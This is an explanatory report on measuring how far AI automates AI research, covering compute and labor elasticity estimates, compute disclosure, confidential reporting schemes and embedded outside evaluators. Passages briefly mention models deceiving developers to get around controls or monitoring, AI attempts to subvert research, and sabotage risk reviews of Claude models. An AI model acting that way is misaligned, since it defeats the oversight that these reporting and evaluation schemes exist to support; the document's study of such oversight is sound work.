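Rate of improvement in algorithms = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

A is the current quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. φ describes whether better algorithms make further improvements easier to find, and λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If the elasticity is above 1, explosive growth requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If it is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort, so φ alone must exceed 1. They find this implausible because a constant number of human researchers could then cause explosive growth without help from AI.

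This second condition may be too strict. If better algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips, both inputs grow together, and an explosion is possible even if the elasticity is low. Whitfill and Wu's experiments version rules this out by assuming that the experiments a company needs grow in step with its newest models.

### How ordinary errors reverse the conclusion

Suppose an analyst studies a company over several years and finds that compute per researcher rose 8-fold while wages rose 4-fold relative to the price of compute. The elasticity is log 8 ÷ log 4, or 1.5. The analyst concludes that abundant AI labor could make up for a shortage of compute.

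The company's records might show that the number of researchers grew by twice the factor the analyst thought. In that case, compute per researcher rose only 4-fold, and the elasticity is 1.0. Alternatively, the headcount might be right but the wage data might leave out pay in shares. If total pay rose 16-fold relative to the price of compute, the elasticity is log 8 ÷ log 16, or 0.75. The table shows what each elasticity would imply for research effort with fixed compute, if compute is currently half of research spending.

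| Data used | Compute per researcher | Relative wages | Elasticity | Effort with 100 times the labor | Effort with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original measurements | 8-fold | 4-fold | 1.5 | 22 times | No limit |
| Corrected headcount | 4-fold | 4-fold | 1.0 | 10 times | No limit |
| Corrected wages | 8-fold | 16-fold | 0.75 | 4.5 times | 8 times |
| Both corrected | 4-fold | 16-fold | 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |

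Both errors are plausible. LinkedIn showed about twice as many people at OpenAI as press reports did, and shares made up about two thirds of staff costs at OpenAI's British subsidiary. The wage error in the table would require salary to fall from nearly all of a researcher's pay to about a quarter of it, which is a large change but could happen at a startup whose share price rose sharply.

Correcting errors in the data can also raise the estimated elasticity. Whitfill and Wu's headcounts include salespeople, and AI companies have been hiring many of them. If the number of researchers in the example had grown only half as much as total staff, compute per researcher would have risen 16-fold and the elasticity would be 2.0.

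A headcount error can even have the opposite effect, depending on where the wages come from. Whitfill and Wu calculated DeepMind's average wage by dividing its staff costs by its headcount. If the analyst in the example had done the same, doubling the growth in headcount would also have halved the growth in wages. The elasticity would then be log 4 ÷ log 2, or 2.0, whereas the same correction gave 1.0 when the wages came from a separate source. So an analyst who knows that a headcount is wrong can't tell which way the result will move without tracing every figure that depends on it.

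### Criticism of the data

Whitfill soon argued that more analysis of such data would achieve little. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) examined a related quantity called the returns to research. The returns are 1 if doubling research effort doubles the efficiency of AI software, and 2 if it quadruples the efficiency. Returns above 1 would allow AI systems to improve each other at an accelerating pace, as long as limited compute didn't slow them down.

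In one calculation, Ho and Whitfill used figures for OpenAI since late 2022:

Returns = growth in software efficiency ÷ (compute's share × growth in compute + labor's share × growth in staff)

They estimated that software efficiency tripled each year, while OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold. The natural logarithms of these growth factors are 1.1, 1.3 and 0.85. They used two thirds as compute's share of research spending. The result is 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), or about 0.96, just below the threshold.

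A modest change in the data would move the estimate across the threshold. The staff growth figure covers the whole company, and if the number of researchers grew half as fast, the estimated returns would be 1.09. Compute's share of research spending was also a guess. OpenAI's 2024 budget listed $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which puts compute's share at 59%. Ho and Whitfill got about 75% after excluding staff who didn't do research and adding stock compensation and other research costs. They used a figure near the middle of the two.

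The assumption about how easily labor can substitute for compute matters more than either of these numbers. If compute is fixed and the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, only labor, which makes up a third of the research effort, can grow. The relevant returns then drop from 0.96 to about 0.32, which is so far below the threshold that no plausible correction to the headcount would raise them to it.

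Ho and Whitfill also point out that a company benefits from research beyond what its own staff and compute produce. OpenAI uses ideas from academic papers, for example, but nobody knows how much compute academics used each year. Staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than at AI companies, so including universities would lower the estimated growth in research effort and raise the estimated returns. Counting published papers instead of staff has a similar problem, because language models rely on ideas from other fields, such as the residual connection, a design feature that came largely from computer vision research.

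They recommend experiments in which a company gives randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and measures how much each group discovers. This would directly test whether people with less compute can make up for it with better ideas, and it would avoid most of the problems with headcounts and wages. However, only a few organizations could test whether an idea works at the largest scale, because that takes as much compute as training a leading model.

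More recent work has not resolved the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still refers to the two 2025 studies when it discusses experimental compute as a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the conditions under which AI can replace human research labor and leaves compute bottlenecks to future research.

The choice of model also affects how much past progress is attributed to AI. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to give them more compute. His model makes software progress proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, which assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labor and compute.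 Doubling labor alone then makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling compute as well makes it twice as fast. After allowing for extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than 50% of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic could narrow this disagreement by publishing how much compute it uses for research each quarter.

### Anthropic's correction of outside estimates

Outsiders rarely find out how accurate their compute estimates were. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave them a partial answer in December 2026, when he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some of the most capable models available. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports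 that another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said some took far fewer. McCandlish conceded that disclosing this hurt Anthropic competitively but thought the subject had become too important to keep quiet about.

This had happened before on a smaller scale. Willison (2025) quotes a correction by the business professor Ethan Mollick. After he published an article, Anthropic contacted him to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

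One outside estimator revised the numbers in response to the 2026 statement. Vladimir Nesov, commenting under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, explained an earlier guess that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or the work of about 50,000 H100 chips. Nesov now thinks it more likely that 25,000 chips were used, and that they calculated with 16-bit rather than 8-bit numbers. An H100 can do only half as many 16-bit operations in the same time, so the new guess implies about a quarter as many operations. Each change halves the estimate, and the second can't be inferred from the number of chips.

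Kaplan's statement is useful evidence but only a partial check. It gives an upper limit for most of the year's models rather than a figure for each one, and Nesov notes that the largest models could still exceed the limit. Anthropic also has a reason to look efficient, because it is about to sell shares. A wish to escape regulation doesn't explain the statement, though. Since June, the company has recommended that regulators lower their threshold for large developers' models from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, which McCandlish says would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers.

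Overestimates of compute can make algorithmic progress look too slow. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each model, and then separated the contributions of compute and algorithms:

Capability = k × log(training compute) + b

The number k is how much capability rises with compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms. Comparing larger and smaller models that Meta had trained with the same methods gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

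Suppose analysts estimate an older model's compute correctly but overestimate a newer model's fourfold. They will credit compute with some of the improvement that came from better algorithms. Their estimate of a 6-fold yearly gain in efficiency would then be too low. The true gain is 24-fold if the models are a year apart and 12-fold if they are two years apart. But if the analysts overestimated both models' compute fourfold, the errors cancel out and the gain is still 6-fold.

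Kaplan's statement is about 2026 models, so it doesn't directly correct the sixfold estimate, which came out in 2025. That estimate was already very uncertain because of k. Two of Meta's model families gave yearly gains of about 4-fold and 5-fold, while a third gave 20-fold, and Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. The full range ran from no gain to 50-fold.

Misjudging the scale of training also makes the gain harder to interpret, because some new methods help only when a company uses a lot of compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company that adopted it while scaling up would seem to make a lot of algorithmic progress, even though it had made only one discovery. Epoch AI's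 *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of such methods, along with better training data, may explain much of the measured progress. Davidson thinks the effect on forecasts of an intelligence explosion is probably small, but says it depends on how companies measure progress internally, and asks them to publish the data.

Correcting the compute figures could therefore change the outlook in both directions. If the final compute figure in the earlier example was twice the true one, compute per researcher rose only 4-fold and the elasticity falls from 1.5 to 1.0, which makes a compute bottleneck look more likely. But a lower compute figure also raises the estimate of algorithmic progress. Replacing the threefold yearly gain in Ho and Whitfill's calculation with a sixfold one raises the returns from 0.96 to 1.56, which makes an explosion look more likely.

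### What a 90% interval leaves out

Epoch AI estimates companies' chip use from the outside and reports how uncertain its estimates are. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. If Epoch AI's assumptions are right, there's a 90% chance that the true number is in that range.

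The estimate starts from OpenAI's statement that its compute drew about 1.9 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI converts this into a number of chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling when OpenAI expanded. It assigns a range of values to each uncertain step, such as the rounding of the power figure and the delay between a chip's sale and its use. It also allows a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads. It then repeats the calculation with different values drawn from these ranges, and the interval contains the middle 90% of the results.

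As a check, Epoch AI made a separate estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing. This gave 1.64 million for the end of 2025, very close to the first figure, and 506,000 for the end of 2024, compared with 384,000 from the power data. The intervals overlap, but estimated growth in 2025 falls from 4.5-fold with the power data to 3.2-fold with the spending data. An elasticity calculation depends on growth, so its result would also vary with the method.

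The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Epoch AI relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. Because OpenAI may have been biased about a rival, Epoch AI used a wider range, from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three quarters as much capacity as OpenAI, although it spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have cheaper chips or may have expanded late in the year, but the two sources may also count different things. The range reflects Epoch AI's judgment of how wrong the memo could be, and it is too narrow if the memo is further off than that.

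An interval also doesn't cover disagreements about what to count. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's. Epoch AI includes this compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, but not for OpenAI, which doesn't. It estimates that this choice could change the totals by 10 to 25%. It also isn't sure how much of Google DeepMind's compute supports Google's ordinary business instead of advanced AI.

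The intervals also do not separate the chips companies use for research from those that serve customers, and Whitfill and Wu would need research compute alone. If OpenAI used between 40% and 70% of its chips for research (an invented range), the interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million would become roughly 0.5 to 1.5 million. The count also assumes that every chip runs at the speed on its specification sheet. Real speeds are lower and vary between companies, as Nesov's revision of the Opus estimate illustrates.

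Errors shared by several estimates are easy to overlook because each estimate's uncertainty interval looks reasonable by itself. For example, Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic uses the Nvidia chip mix from its model of OpenAI. If that mix is wrong, both companies' totals will be wrong in the same direction, so the ratio between them may be fairly accurate even though their sum is not. An analyst who treated the two errors as independent would be too confident about the sum.

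Whitfill and Wu's results show that a confidence interval can capture little of the uncertainty about which model to use. With the larger of the standard errors they report, a 95% interval for the elasticity runs from about 1.3 to 3.9 when they measure compute in operations, and from about −0.9 to 0.7 when they measure it in experiments. The intervals don't overlap, and someone who saw only one would think the data had settled whether compute limits progress.

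## How could sensitive data be shared without being published?

Whitfill and Wu had to guess how much compute companies used for research. The companies know the real amounts and could give them to a few economists who agreed to publish only the resulting elasticity. This can improve the public estimate, and a rival would learn very little from that one number.

Companies can limit who sees their figures in four main ways:

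| Arrangement | Who sees a company's figures | Who checks them | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse public summary | Everyone, but only as a range or general description | Usually nobody outside the company | A rough figure for each company |
| Industry total | Whoever adds up the figures | The same body, if it has the power to do so | One figure for the whole industry |
| Confidential report to government | A few officials | The officials, if they have enough staff and legal powers | Whatever the government publishes, which may be nothing |
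| Auditors or evaluators inside the company | A few outside specialists | The specialists, using the company's own records | Their conclusions, after any redactions |

The invented company's research staff fell from 600 to 540. If it published only that it had between 500 and 1,000 researchers, nobody outside would notice the fall. An industry total would hide the fall if other companies were hiring. An official who received the exact figures would see the fall and could ask for an explanation. An evaluator inside the company could also find out what the remaining 540 people do, by looking at their work and talking to their managers.

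Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly as industry totals. They suggest four candidates: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, the division of compute, and the capital share. Companies are unlikely to publish most of these voluntarily because they are sensitive.

They also want companies to track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other research, how automation affects human oversight, and how far automation has gone. To measure the last of these, they suggest starting with headcount, the division of compute and the capital share. They recommend that third parties, such as nonprofit research organizations, estimate headcount and compute use from public sources and create surveys and time-tracking software.

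Companies' results would be easier to combine if they used the same surveys and software. For example, OpenAI counts project managers in its research organization as researchers. If another company left them out, an industry total would mix two definitions, and a change in either company's definition would look like a change in staff.

### Why industry totals protect little

Suppose three companies have 6,000 researchers in total, and a government agency publishes only that number. The first company knows that it has 2,500 researchers and has read that the second has 2,000. It can subtract both from the total and learn that the third has 1,500, although the third has published nothing.

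The first company could estimate the third company's number fairly closely even if the second had kept its number secret. If LinkedIn profiles suggested that the second company had between 1,800 and 2,200 researchers, the third would have between 1,300 and 1,700.

Statistical agencies have rules to prevent this. They often withhold a total if it covers fewer than three companies, or if one company could use it to estimate another's figure too closely. The total of 6,000 might pass both tests if nobody had published a headcount. The second company could then work out only that the largest had at most 4,000 researchers, which is 60% above the actual number. But the agency can't stop a company from publishing its own figure later. Anthropic's filing revealed its total staff in October 2026, so anyone who already had an industry total for that date could have subtracted Anthropic's staff from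 it.

Including smaller companies would help only a little. Adding 20 companies with about 100 researchers each would raise the total to 8,000, but a rival could subtract roughly 2,000 to account for them. One company's capital share is harder to work out from an industry-wide percentage, because a rival would need to know how much each company spends on research as well as the other companies' shares.

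Companies could produce a total without showing their figures to anyone. Each would split its number into three random parts that add up to it, and send one part to each of three independent organizations. Each organization would add up the parts it received, and the three sums would add up to the industry total. No organization could work out a company's number unless all three cooperated. Employers in Boston have used a similar method to study pay gaps between men and women. With this method, companies don't have to trust any one organization with their data. But a rival can still subtract its own figure from the result to get the others' combined total, and nobody can check whether a company entered the right number.

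### Delay, broad ranges and added noise

An agency can make subtraction less precise by rounding the total. If it rounds to the nearest 1,000, a published 6,000 could mean anything from 5,500 to 6,500, so the first company learns only that the third has between 1,000 and 2,000 researchers. But rounding also distorts changes. If the industry cut its research staff by 7%, from 6,000 to 5,600, the published total would still be 6,000, while a 10% cut, to 5,400, would lower the published total to 5,000 and look like a 17% cut.

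Publishing data late protects companies that change quickly. If the agency published the total a year late, the first company would learn that the third had 1,500 researchers last year. If the third had since grown by 20% to 100%, it would now have between 1,800 and 3,000. But policymakers need quickly changing figures soon. With a one-year delay, the public would still not know about the surge in OpenAI researchers' use of AI in 2026.

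The agency could also add a random number, called noise, to the total before publishing it, as the US Census Bureau did with the 2020 census. The noise would obscure individual companies' figures much more than the industry total. Suppose the random number is between −600 and 600 about 95% of the time. The first company's estimate for the third could then be wrong by 600 out of 1,500, or 40%, while the published industry total would usually be within 10% of the truth.

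But noise makes changes harder to see. When readers compare two years' totals, the errors in both affect the difference, which can easily be wrong by about 850. A real cut of 600 researchers could go unnoticed. If the agency published a total with new noise every quarter, readers could average four totals and halve the error, but so could the first company. The agency could prevent this by adding the same random number every time. But then the change in the total would be exact, and the first company might be able to work out how many people the third had hired.

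Officials who receive the exact figures lose none of this accuracy. This is a strong argument for confidential reporting, at least for decisions the government has to make itself.

### What current law requires

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires a company to report its research headcount, researchers' pay or capital share. These laws are about risk, and they require other information only where it helps to assess a model or its dangers.

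California's *SB 53* places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must publish, among other things, its approach to "managing catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use. An analysis for the California Legislature says these summaries are due every three months, though a company can propose another schedule. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

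A company could use headcount or compute figures as evidence in such an assessment, as Anthropic used a staff survey in its risk report. But the law leaves that choice to the company, which can also redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes.

SB 53 partly covers one of the measures that Chan and colleagues want governments to collect. Developers must report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The state will therefore learn about the most serious attempts at subversion, but probably not about the minor ones, which might show a trend earlier.

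From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report of anonymized, combined information about incidents. Only a few companies are large enough to face the heaviest duties, so readers may still be able to guess which company was involved in an incident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and is similar to California's law. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, but can redact what they publish. They must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

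The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record "the computational resources used to train the model" and share this information with the European AI Office if it asks. The office must protect trade secrets, so the public may never see the figure. The figure also covers only a single model, so it doesn't show how much compute a company uses for all its research or for agents that help its own staff.

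Companies that sign the Act's code of practice also tell the AI Office how they use their most capable models to develop others. They have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce risks. European officials may therefore learn more than the public about the automation of AI research, but the code does not entitle them to a regular count of researchers.

An older US system, the Census Bureau's Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey, collects data that are closer to what analysts want. It covers how much companies spend on research and development and how many people work on it. Selected companies must answer, and officials who reveal a company's answers can go to prison. The government publishes only statistics, usually more than a year later, and can't use the answers to regulate a company. The survey shows that confidential reporting of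 headcount and spending is practical, although it wasn't designed to measure automation.

### What outside reviewers have seen

In 2025 Anthropic let METR examine its internal evidence on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. METR read an unredacted report, interviewed key employees and asked about compute, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", which adjusts for improvements in algorithms. METR found the estimate important to its conclusions but agreed that Anthropic should redact it. The public learned that METR had taken the estimate into account, but not what it was.

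METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, and could publish the questions but not the answers. The review still improved what the public could read. METR's drafts included six significant criticisms, and the final version had three, partly because Anthropic had revised its report.

Reviewers also need the right to publish. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's entire March 2026 review of its report on Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It didn't, but METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the model's scale and training had changed. METR was free to tell people that it was doing the review, so a veto would probably have attracted attention.

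Anthropic redacted five passages of its report and marked four of them as intellectual property. METR found that one of those four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR also thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of the five passages with little downside. An outsider who saw only the redacted report could not have made either judgment.

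METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that began in February 2026 and reviewed four companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally, and about trends in the pace of progress. METR wrote private reports and then a public one. The pilot's purpose was to assess risks from AI agents, but it is probably the closest any outside organization has come to comparing automation across companies using internal data.

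Six METR employees began working inside Anthropic in October. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto their published conclusions. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to share publicly. METR might therefore see how much compute goes to research but be able to publish only its conclusions from that figure.

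OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access for outside researchers. In November the company announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the pilot as a voluntary step with credible partners, but agrees that it doesn't keep the promise.

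Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as selected tests and many transcripts. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can ask Transluce to redact any non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI hasn't released. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

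The restriction on unreleased models would be a serious problem for measuring automation, because a company may use its newest model for research well before releasing it. However, Transluce can publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know where evidence is missing.

Six Apollo Research staff will work within OpenAI for four months under different restrictions, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If a manager said that a team had stopped hiring because agents now did the work, Apollo would need that confirmation or independent evidence before publishing the claim. If OpenAI refused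 to confirm something, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

### Proposals for new rules

OpenAI favors a law that would make companies track their progress publicly, which would stop a company from reporting only when the results looked good. OpenAI also wants some control over how outside reviewers publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay makes sense for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit before it is fixed, but there's no similar reason to delay publishing a headcount.

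In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that evaluators work inside every frontier AI company (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). They would have ongoing access similar to an employee's, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators whether or not other companies followed.

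*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five principles for legislation: evaluators inside companies, risk assessments, testing and auditing, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and controls on the overall pace of development. Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI. Enforcing a speed limit on it would require measuring how much AI speeds up research, which outsiders can't do well with public data. Evaluators who could see compute records and talk to researchers would have a much better chance.

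Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason to put evaluators inside companies. A model can cause serious harm while a company uses it internally, long before release, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Testing only the finished model would miss both kinds of risk.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that nobody has settled how to fund the evaluators. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposal has had little support outside Anthropic.

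### Leaks, capture, cost and false figures

Companies can reasonably fear that governments will leak their data. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and stole unpublished company results, which traders used to make more than $4 million. California can also share incident reports with other state agencies and the federal government, so more people may see them than the company expected. The best protection is to collect less. A thief would gain little from a company's capital share, which is a single percentage, but a lot from a list of every project and the chips assigned to it. A regulator could also leave the most detailed records at the company and send inspectors to read them there.

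Evaluators who work closely with a company may become reluctant to criticize it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR itself has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

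Government supervisors can also be too deferential to the companies they oversee. In 2014 journalists published secret recordings by Carmen Segarra, a former bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who accused colleagues of deferring too much to Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed denied the accusation.

Some current arrangements reduce the risk of capture. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But a company can still end a voluntary arrangement. A law could guarantee access and have a public body choose and pay the evaluators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects more broadly to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow.

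Reporting rules could also favor large companies. In *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*, Ojha points out that big AI companies can hire lawyers and auditors, while smaller ones "get the bill". When Anthropic proposed mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse it of trying to lock in its own dominance. SB 53 addresses this concern by placing its heaviest duties only on companies with high revenue. Headcount and spending figures would also be cheap to report because companies already keep them, whereas a permanent team of evaluators would be expensive. Exempting small companies has a drawback, though, because an industry total hides each company's figures less well when fewer companies contribute to it.

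Companies might also submit false or misleading figures. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could understate its automation because it fears government intervention. They suggest that outside organizations check the results, or collect the data themselves using the same methods at every company. In one such check, METR found a mistake in Anthropic's summary of its staff survey. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but that ban might not cover a wrong headcount.

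A regulator could easily check some figures against other records, such as total staff against payroll tax returns and spending on compute against suppliers' invoices. It would be harder to catch a company that gave the right total but put people in the wrong category. Suppose the invented company, with 3,000 staff, reports 540 researchers. An evaluator picks 200 of the other 2,460 employees at random, looks at what they do, and finds that 16 of them do AI research. That rate of 8% suggests the company left out about 200 researchers, with a likely range of roughly 100 to 290. The evaluator would need access to staff and their work, but could publish the corrected number of researchers without identifying anyone.
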